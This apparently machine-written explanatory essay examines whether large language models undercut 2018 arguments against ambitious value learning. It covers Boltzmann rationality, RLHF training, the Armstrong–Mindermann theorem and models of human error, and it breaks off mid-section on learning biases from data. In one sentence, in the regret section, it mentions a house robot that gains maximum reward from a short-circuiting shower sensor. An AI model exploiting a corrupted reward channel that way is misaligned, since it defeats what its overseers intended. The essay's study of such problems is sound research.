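# Whether large language models undercut the 2018 case against ambitious value learning

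## Ambitious value learning and how language models are trained

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system learns what people want from data about them, without anyone having to write it down. Its most demanding form, ambitious value learning, aims to define human values well enough that an AI far more capable than people could safely maximize them as defined. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah began to collect the main arguments about this idea in *Value Learning*, an essay series on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety work. The arguments were discouraging. People make mistakes, so a system has to tell their mistakes from their values if it is to do better than they do. The essays argued that behavior alone does not reveal the difference, and that human error is too complicated to model correctly by hand.

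*Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019), an announcement for a reading group at the University of Cambridge, described ambitious value learning as the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, and as almost the only way to solve the problem for anyone who pictures AI as pursuing long-term goals.

The large language models developed since the 2018 essays learn from text that includes moral argument, advice, confession and a great deal of psychology about where human judgment goes wrong. They can describe both people's values and people's biases in ordinary words. People disagree about whether this ability removes the difficulty the essays raised. The answer depends on exactly what the essays asked for and what training a language model achieves.

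### What Shah asked for

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah presented ambitious value learning as a possible solution to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior one would want from an AI system. Computing that behavior is a separate task, so a definition can count as a solution even if it is hopelessly impractical, as long as it would pick out the right behavior in theory.

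The AI that Shah describes has an explicit utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and it takes the actions it expects to score highest. (The argument is the same if one calls this a "reward function".) Shah did not defend this picture of an AI but assumed it to see what would follow. The function is learned from human behavior through machine learning, because people who try to write one themselves are likely to get details wrong, and even small errors can lead to bad results.

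He also granted the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from experiments that nobody could run, such as placing a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of her life so far, and recording what she does. These assumptions remove the practical worries that the AI will act on its utility function before the learning has settled, meet circumstances that its data failed to cover, or get stuck at a poor solution during training. No larger dataset or faster computer will answer an objection that holds even under these assumptions, but answering the objection would not resolve the practical worries.

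Readers of the essay questioned whether there is anything for the AI to learn. One commenter pointed out that different experiences would have made someone a different person with different values, which is a problem for the experiment with false memories. Shah conceded that if values shift in this way, the problem extends to any scheme in which an AI optimizes a single utility function. He gave less weight to the objection that people contradict themselves and so have no true utility function, arguing that one could in principle rank all possible courses of action, take the best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. Another commenter replied that "best" relies on a standard nobody knows how to specify. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively, and added that failing to find the perfect function might lose very little value.

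Narrow value learning is a less ambitious goal. Shah's later essay *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) describes methods that produce the behavior people want in some limited domain, without guaranteeing it in novel situations. The simplest method is imitation, but a system that copies its supervisor can at best match her. Learning from her preferences can take the system further, because people can often judge a performance that they could not give themselves. Ambitious value learning aims to learn the criteria behind such judgments and apply them to situations nobody has judged yet. Shah thought this especially hard because people have not yet developed criteria for truly new situations. The difference between narrow and ambitious value learning is partly one of degree. A program that learns which food someone likes is very narrow, one that learns her life goals and helps her reach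 them is much less so, and one that behaves well on every possible input comes close to the ambitious version.

Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) gives an economic reason for insisting on exceeding human performance. If the safe methods stop at the human level, people will probably turn to unsafe methods that surpass it.

### Policies, rewards and noisy choices

Suppose that Maria travels to work each morning by bicycle or by bus. Her policy describes what she would do in every situation. For example, she cycles when it is dry and takes the bus when it rains or when a tire is flat. Her reward function gives each option a number in each situation. On a dry day, cycling might be worth 2 to her and the bus 1, while in the rain cycling might be worth −2 and the bus still 1. Her policy can be worked out from these numbers by picking the option with the larger one each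 time. Reinforcement learning works in this direction, from rewards to a policy, usually by trial and error.

In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, an observer sees only Maria's mornings and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and noted that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. Maria's rewards could all be ten times larger and her policy would still be optimal. They could also all be zero, which would make every way of getting to work, including hers, trivially optimal. Ng and Russell suggested, as a rule of thumb, favoring the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones.

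Their formulation has no room for slips. If Maria takes the bus on one dry morning, that morning contradicts the numbers above. Researchers therefore turned to a model of noisy choice, Boltzmann rationality, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write in its simplest form as

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the total for all options. The parameter β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

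If Maria has a low β of 0.5, then on a dry day cycling gets a weight of exp(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.72 and the bus gets exp(0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.65, so she cycles with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65), or about 62%. With a β of 5, the weights are about 22,026 and 148, and she cycles 99.3% of the time. For a given β, only the gap between the rewards affects these probabilities. In the rain the gap is three points instead of one, so even with a β of 0.5 she makes the wrong choice on just 18% of mornings, compared with 38% on dry ones. Part of the model's appeal is that it makes errors rarer when they lose more reward.

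An observer who assumes the wrong β can misjudge a person's preferences badly. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Maria prefers the bicycle by one point and that she prefers the bus by one point, then sees her take the bus on a dry day. If the observer assumes β = 0.5, the probability of the true hypothesis, that she prefers the bicycle, drops from 50% to 38%. If the observer assumes β = 5, it drops below 1%. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, and they advise erring on the low side. They also found that fitting β to data improved the inferred rewards even for people with systematic biases, which the formula does not describe. To fit β, they had people give feedback while pursuing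 a reward function that the researchers already knew. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that some such calibration is unavoidable, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Jeon and colleagues applied the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and switching a robot off, changing only the set of options and how each option translates into robot behavior. But the formula doesn't account for systematic errors. If Maria takes the bus because every morning she overestimates how cold the ride will be, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that she likes buses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the model is useful but calls for richer accounts of human limits, arguing that accurate inference about values requires them.

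### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with other politicians, an executive order and some facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

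Instruction tuning comes next. The prediction task stays the same, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to answer requests.

After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that became standard when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For the instruction-tuning stage, with about 13,000 prompts, the labelers wrote model answers. For the following stage, with 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score, r, for any response to a prompt. The link between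 scores and human choices is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β set to 1. Statisticians call this case the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the preferences that labelers expressed. Under the formula, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal scores, and prefers the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is one point and 88% when it is two. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations.

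In the final stage, the model writes responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model is now the policy, in the same sense as Maria's. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for moving far from the instruction-tuned model, because the score only approximates what people prefer and a model can overfit to it.

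The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even chose an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

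RLHF works much like the 2018 proposal: it uses a Boltzmann model to infer a reward function from human choices, then optimizes against that function. But the reward model scores single responses to the kinds of requests that customers send, the penalty deliberately limits the optimization, and users receive the policy, which need not contain an explicit utility function. In Shah's terms, this is narrow value learning over an unusually wide domain. RLHF also uses the proposal's simple model of human error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as still the standard approach, which treats raters' departures from their true preferences as uniform noise rather than bias.

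Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a more hopeful program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which appeared in the same month as Shah's first essays. They suggested learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. They assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, since most people manage to learn what others want and machine learning had already handled fuzzy concepts such as the difference between cats and dogs. They also assumed that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They did not promise success, and they set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

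Lambert describes current leading models as the product of many rounds of training, in which RLHF is one component. Some methods learn from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, others take part of their feedback from AI systems, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Questions about what people value rarely have answers that a program can check, so how a model handles them depends mainly on the preference stage and on what it learned in pretraining. How much each contributes is unsettled. Lambert thinks that light post-training mostly draws out what a base model already contains, but doubts that this holds for the much heavier training of the newest systems.

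Writers who have revisited the 2018 case in light of language models hold broadly three views. Some think that language models supply the missing assumptions, because human text is full of judgments about which acts express a person's values and which are mistakes. Others think that the models already provide a good enough account of human values, so it was never necessary to find an exact utility function behind behavior. And some think that the objections still apply, because a system trained on human text and ratings learns human errors along with human values, and nothing in its training guarantees that its verdicts would be safe to maximize.

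## The 2018 proof that behavior alone does not reveal values

Boltzmann rationality assumes that Maria's mistakes are random, and rarer when more is at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if we drop this assumption without making others, no amount of behavior is enough to learn both her mistakes and her values. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had sketched the argument two months earlier in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. Shah reposted it in his 2018 series, and the full paper appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

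### One policy, many readings

Suppose Maria eats a salad at noon and a slice of cake at night every day. That is her policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). For Maria, R is a reward function that gives each food at each time of day a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, takes in a reward function and returns a policy. It includes all her reasoning, biases and lapses. A pair is compatible with Maria's policy if p(R) = π, that is, if someone with those values and that way of choosing would eat exactly what Maria eats.

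The observer in the proof knows Maria's policy for every situation she could face, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The policy includes what she would say if someone asked her about the cake. Her answers are also behavior that the observer has to explain, since she may be mistaken or insincere about her motives.

At least five pairs fit her meals:

| Reading | What Maria values (R) | How she chooses (p) | What an AI maximizing R would serve |
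|---|---|---|---|
| Full rationality | Salad at noon, cake at night | Always picks what she values more | Salad at noon, cake at night |
| Weak will | Salad at both meals | Chooses well at noon, gives in at night | Salad at both meals |
| Self-denial | Cake at both meals | Deprives herself at noon, chooses well at night | Cake at both meals |
| Full anti-rationality | Cake at noon, salad at night | Always picks what she values less | Cake at noon, salad at night |
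| Indifference | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |

Two foods and two meals allow only four menus, and each is the best under some reading. Most people would dismiss anti-rationality and indifference at once. But friends might seriously attribute either weak will or self-denial to Maria, and those two readings imply opposite menus.

All five readings predict the same meals, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. Someone who starts out believing that weakness of will is four times as likely as self-denial will still believe it after observing a thousand dinners. In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a joke theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Any experiment that refuted the angel theory would also refute general relativity,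 but a physicist who only wants predictions can use either. The choice between readings of Maria matters because an AI that maximizes her supposed values will act differently under each one. A commenter on the post gave a harsher example. An AI might conclude that people really want heroin, since those who try it go on to seek it, and that everyone else is mistaken to abstain.

Economists face the same ambiguity when they infer welfare from choices. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) describes choice data that fit a population of rational people, half of them with one strong taste and half with another. The same data fit a population in which everyone has the same mild taste and half the people choose irrationally. Which policy would make these people better off depends on the economist's interpretation.

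Taking behavior at face value, as the full-rationality reading does, can leave people worse off. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a service that recommends one video a day to users who have tastes and also weaknesses for tricks such as cliffhangers. A recommender that knew both and picked the video each user was most likely to finish got its videos watched about 77% of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A recommender that picked the video each user would like best got its videos watched about 46% of the time and left users better off. The simulation assumes the distinction between tastes and weaknesses, so it illustrates why the distinction matters but doesn't help to draw it in real behavior.

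### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, so p(R) = π whatever R is. Suppose Maria eats salad at noon and cake at night. Even a reward function that gives the highest reward to skipping both meals fits her behavior when paired with this planner. Behavior therefore puts no restriction on R, and it rules out only those planners that cannot produce the observed policy for any reward function.

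This goes further than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described for people who choose optimally. Seeing such a person act in many environments can remove much of that ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, even when the planner is known, behavior fixes the reward function only up to a "shaping" term, which adds a bonus for each state and offsets it exactly with a penalty for entering that state. Such a term does not change which policy is best in the environment where the observer saw the behavior. When the planner is unknown, the remaining reward functions include ones under which opposite behavior is best, and new environments do not help. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) contains a theorem of the same form, that every biased user of an AI system behaves exactly like some unbiased user in a different world.

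Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as a case of David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also put it in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy, one adds up the chance of that policy under every possible planner, weighted by how probable each planner is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

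Without some prior view of which planners are probable, P(p), the sum has no value. Maria's meals do not supply that view.

### How much an AI could lose

An AI that does not know Maria's reward function might still try to act cautiously, so that it does tolerably well whatever she values. The measure of its success is regret, the gap between the reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn:

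Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy for R) − (value of π for R)

Suppose the AI orders Maria's dinner for ten evenings, and she either values each cake at 1 and each salad at 0, or the reverse. If it orders k cakes, the total value to her is k in the first case and 10 − k in the second. The maximum regret is 10, which occurs, for example, if it orders ten salads and she values only cake. Hedging with five of each limits the regret to 5, half the maximum, and any other mix risks more.

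The general bound has the same form. For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents with unreliable reward signals, such as a house robot that discovers that its sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers maximum reward. Their proof pairs every reward function with its opposite, so that a policy's total rewards under the two always add up to the same number, as k and 10 − k do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an equally small example. An agent that may be meant to stay in either of two places can do no better than go back and forth, and it loses half of the attainable value whichever place was intended.

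The bound describes the worst case, so it does not imply that an AI would usually do this badly. Someone who thinks the weak-will reading is much likelier than the others can expect a far smaller loss. One of the three anonymous reviewers whose comments NIPS (2018) published also denied that the bound was new. The reviewer argued that the planner plays the same role as the faulty sensor in earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, and that the result carries over with little effort. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the 2018 paper's real contribution.

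### Why simplicity does not help

No Free Lunch theorems, which are common in machine learning, show that no method can succeed while every possibility remains open. The usual way around them is Occam's razor. For example, when many curves pass through the same ten points, one bets on the simplest. Perhaps an observer could likewise list all the pairs compatible with Maria's policy and choose the simplest.

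Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of a thing. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy while revealing nothing about the person:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. Maria values nothing, and her planner returns "salad at noon, cake at night" regardless.
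- A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does. Salad at noon and cake at night each score 1, the alternatives score 0, and she picks the higher number.
- An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. What she does scores −1, the alternatives score 0, and she picks the lower number.

All three take little extra code to describe, given a program for the policy. The indifferent planner is that program with an instruction to ignore the reward function. The reward for the greedy planner needs a short test that runs the program and returns 1 if the action matches. The greedy planner itself is a simple loop that picks the highest number, and the anti-greedy version adds two minus signs. Applying p to R in any compatible pair yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The complexity of the degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant, c,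 of that of the simplest pair.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the simplest compatible pair for a real person takes 1,000,000 bits, c is 1,000 bits, and the pair that her friends would recognize as a fair account of her values and failings takes 1,050,000 bits. The degenerate pairs take at most 1,001,000 bits. An observer who uses the usual formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, and so would judge the friends' account at least 2^49,000 times less probable than "she values whatever she does".

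Forbidding the three degenerate pairs would still leave a further problem. Let −R be the reward function with every sign reversed, and −p the planner that does with −R what p does with R. Then (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R), and its description is only two minus signs longer or shorter. For Maria, "values salad, chooses well at noon and badly at night" becomes "values cake, chooses badly at noon and well at night". This turns weak will into self-denial, and neither description is noticeably simpler. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has objected to conclusions of this kind by noting that nobody takes the chess champion Garry Kasparov's wins for failed attempts to lose.

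How much the result proves depends on c. If two minus signs add 20 bits, one member of each opposite pair is about a million times more probable than the other, although the theorem gives no reason to think the more probable one is correct. The reviewer who credited Everitt and colleagues with the regret bound also worried that the constants in the draft might be large, and asked for upper limits on them. Armstrong and Mindermann's published paper gives none. It defines a reasonable programming language as one in which the conversions between pairs are short and c seems intuitively low enough.

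Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem needs a reasonable language. Simplicity depends on the language the programs are written in, and they grant that in some languages the theorem is clearly false. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct account of Maria and every other account takes millions of symbols, though the designer would already have to know the correct account. For any two languages, the complexities of an object differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The concession leaves room for a language in which human values have a short description, provided that someone can say where the language comes from.

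Other measures of simplicity also fail, as the paper's appendix shows. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would allow mixtures, such as one in which Maria is indifferent at noon and greedy at night. Machine learning engineers use another kind of preference for simplicity, regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training. In his introduction to Armstrong's post, Shah noted that the proof does not clearly extend to every regularization technique, though he took the proof as a sign that they would fail too.

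Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is longer than the degenerate ones. They point to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify every such effect. They add that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions, so any account contains many choices that the person's behavior does not determine. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe for such an account without finding one.

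This argument has a gap, because an account of Maria can be very complex without being more complex than her policy. The shortest program for her behavior might work by computing her values and then pursuing them imperfectly. Occam's razor would then favor the reasonable account over the degenerate ones, which take the policy and add to it. The paper's best reply is that a reasonable account implies a different size of error in every situation, whereas each degenerate pair implies the same error everywhere. That additional information makes the reasonable account longer unless some short procedure can extract it from the policy, and nobody has found one. The reply is plausible but is not a proof. The reviewer who had asked for limits on the constants accepted a similar explanation from the authors and raised the paper's score.

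### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines one as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs of planner and reward. It may be a prior over planners and rewards, a rule that people are fully rational, or a procedure that uses further facts about the person.

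Most normative assumptions are so ordinary that nobody states them. Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions, such as a rule that moral values matter more than tastes, settle conflicts. A rule that people choose worse when they are tired would support explaining Maria's behavior as weak will rather than self-denial. Gorman and Armstrong compare this to training on partly labeled data, with the assumptions as the labels, and think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

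Programmers can add such assumptions without noticing. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes clickbait as roughly whatever people are likely to click on but would not really want to see. A team training a clickbait filter relies on its own sense of what users want when it chooses the first examples, labels the doubtful cases and corrects the obvious errors. Armstrong thinks this can work well, because evolution has given people very similar assumptions. He expects trouble where the team's assumptions differ from the users', or where the filter is used on unfamiliar material.

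An assumption can be much simpler than the values it picks out. Armstrong describes a short program that searches an agent's code for one part that scores outcomes and another that chooses actions by those scores, then reports the first part as the agent's reward function. The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example where looking inside the agent would help. Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls when her opponent Bob bets with great confidence. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his manner that his hand is better. If the labels in her code mean what they seem to mean, code that computes the odds from the cards would suggest the first motive, and code that reads Bob's behavior would suggest the second. Establishing what the parts of a human brain mean is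 an unsolved problem.

Even knowing an agent's full algorithm does not always reveal its values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Flipping the switch might override what the machine wants, free it to do what it wanted all along, or change what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit the machine's program, which is fully known.

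With the right assumption, behavior can reveal a great deal about values. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers a simulated driver who fails to notice some obstacles. If the observer assumes that the penalties for collisions are known and that only the driver's liking for patches of ice is unknown, no such liking reproduces the driving, and limited attention explains it better. Without that restriction on the possible rewards, the theorem guarantees that some reward function would fit. A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the prizes near it are worth, so her behavior doesn't show which prize she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more.

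People disagree about how many assumptions would be enough. One commenter on Armstrong's reposted essay thought a few obvious ones would do. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he considered this reason enough to reject the idea that people want the opposite of what they choose. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reading is easy to exclude, but replied that so many others are simpler than the right one that excluding them all amounts to writing out the right one by hand. Another reader, commenting on Armstrong's *Reward learning summary*, suggested treating a planner as more probable the better it does on average across randomly chosen goals. This rule would count heavily against anti-rationality and indifference, but it would also rank full rationality above weak will, and so would tend to treat Maria's nightly cake as something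 she values.

The conference reviewers disagreed about how much the result matters in practice. One said the paper made strong claims without human data, and noted that existing methods perform well enough even though they cannot guarantee finding the true reward function. Another welcomed the paper as a theoretical reason to study human irrationality more closely. Armstrong and Mindermann called the result "no reason for despair" and hoped that a few minimal assumptions, plus enough data, would determine the rest. They pointed to an early version of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational agent. In 2023 Armstrong suggested that large language models could provide the minimal assumptions.

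## The 2018 argument that human error is too hard to model

If behavior alone cannot separate people's mistakes from their values, programmers could give a system a mistake model, an account of how people's choices depart from what they value. The system could then use the model to infer those values. Three essays in Shah's series argue that any such model will be wrong, and that a wrong model can mislead a system badly.

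### Why better prediction is not enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the first part of this case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, a 2015 post that Shah included in the series. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to infer from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

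The table for Maria would predict her perfectly, but an AI that acted on it would do exactly what she does. If she always leaves too little time to pack, so would the AI. To do better, it has to separate the mistakes in the table from the behavior worth keeping. Without a model of her errors, more accurate predictions would only make the AI a better imitation of her. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair" in inverse reinforcement learning.

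Machine learning is little help in building an error model, because engineers normally judge a model by its accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model would just reproduce the table. Christiano also doubted that anyone could write an error model by hand. The error models of the time treated people as rational apart from some random noise, whereas real decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thought any principled answer to what the human brain optimizes would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for. He expected a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behavior. He thought cognitive science might one day solve the problem, but would more likely show that the question was badly defined.

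Simple error models work in narrow domains. It is roughly right to assume that a person driving across town wants to arrive and sometimes steers badly. Christiano did not expect such models to work for someone designing a city or running a company.

He also forecast that ordinary progress in AI would probably produce systems that predict human behavior fairly well and match the performance of experts. He was concerned with what people need to know to control AI beyond what they need to know to build it. Pretraining has since confirmed the forecast about prediction, at least for what people write. The main dispute today is whether the problem of telling values from errors remains.

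One reader suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, an AI could fall back on protecting her ability to make her own choices. But this would help only if the AI recognized its uncertainty, and a wrong model of her mistakes can make it confident about what she prefers.

### Confidently wrong

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. His example is a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. For y = x², the best line has a slope of 2 between x = 0 and x = 2, but a slope of 18 between x = 8 and x = 10. More points from either range only help estimate the same slope more precisely. Misspecification differs from overfitting, where a model fits the noise in a small dataset and more data helps.

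A commenter objected that a capable AI would not keep fitting a straight line to data that a quadratic fits better. It would try other curves until it had a well-specified model. That works if the data can reveal the error, but values are a latent variable, meaning that a model uses them to explain observations but no one observes them directly. Steinhardt warned that calling such a variable "the utility function" does not mean it represents what a person values. He suggested judging a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations, though he did not know how to train for this. That test also has limits, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even to an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation.

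In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Owain Evans apply the idea to human values. Some of their examples involve simple ignorance or forgetting. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours may conclude that she wanted a walk. If she keeps forgetting her passwords, an observer who assumes she remembers them may conclude that she likes resetting them.

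Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. An observer sees only whether she works or relaxes each day. The observer assumes that she loses 1 point by doing the work and tries to infer R, the value she places on finishing. A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because delay brings a small penalty and no benefit.

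Real people often put such tasks off because they discount the future hyperbolically. In the standard formula, a cost or benefit t days away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which drops steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose that k is 1, that R is 2.4, and that the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the small penalty for delay, Alice compares two plans:

- Work today: −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2
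- Work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3

She decides to work tomorrow. The next morning she faces the same comparison and puts the work off again. On the ninth day the alternative to working is never finishing, which is worth 0, so she writes the paper.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference programs on this kind of behavior. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that finishing was not worth the effort to her. When she finished on the last day, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting value. The second program included the possibility that Alice discounted hyperbolically, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

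A program may not choose the right explanation even when it is among the options. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal but gets a few details of her plan wrong could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans thought it reasonable to object that the goal would show in how she goes about the task, which would give the second model an advantage. But they pointed to a precedent in language modeling, where programs that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted it better than programs built on the trees linguists use to describe sentences.

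### Bias or value?

Most people would agree that Alice is making a mistake. Evans gave a less clear case in an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. Someone has promised to clean the house, but a friend invites her to a party at the last minute and she accepts. She may have given in to temptation, or she may value living for the moment. Evans thought that telling the two apart is difficult and perhaps impossible in general. A programmer could add hyperbolic discounting to the model. The party would then count as a lapse, but only because the programmer had already decided that plans made in advance matter more than momentary wishes.

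Shah met a similar objection when he used cake as an example of short-term bias in an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan. Filan said that a person can care about her lifespan and still eat some cake, and that such examples are always biased against cake. Shah agreed, and said he only meant that an AI should not conclude too much from seeing someone eat one slice.

Knowing exactly how someone discounts the future is also not enough to infer what is best for her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who buys a gym membership because exercising seems worth it in advance, then finds that she would rather go home. Because her preferences reverse with time, there is no single obvious way to define the best policy for her. Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount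 this way, their behavior generally does not contain enough information about their rewards to identify the best policy.

### How wrong a model can be

Since every mistake model will be somewhat wrong, a lot depends on how quickly small errors in the model become large errors about values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. In the discouraging one, a person's behavior differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, yet the inferred reward function is badly wrong. To get this result, they had the person deviate at exactly the actions the observer happens to record, which they consider unlikely in practice. The encouraging result is a bound:

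expected (reward error)² ≤ (2/c) × model error

The reward error is the distance between the inferred and true parameters of the reward function. The model error is the distance between the assumed and real probabilities of a person's actions, averaged over the situations that person faces. The constant c comes from a smoothness condition, roughly that valuing something more never makes a person less likely to choose it. Under this condition, halving the model error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

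The bound is a good reason to keep improving models of human error, but it assumes that the right model would single out the true reward function. It also can't be used to check how accurate a given model is, because measuring the model's error requires knowing what the person values. Other results are less hopeful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Human irrationality*, treating a biased person as merely noisy harms the inference more than the biases themselves do.

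### Learning the biases from data

Shah and three colleagues tried to avoid choosing a mistake model. In the experiments in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, a neural network learned how simulated people planned by observing their actions. These simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. One planned optimally, and the other five each had a different bias: one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, shortsightedness, or overconfidence or underconfidence about whether their moves would succeed. Each of the six also had a version that chose with random noise, which made twelve in all.

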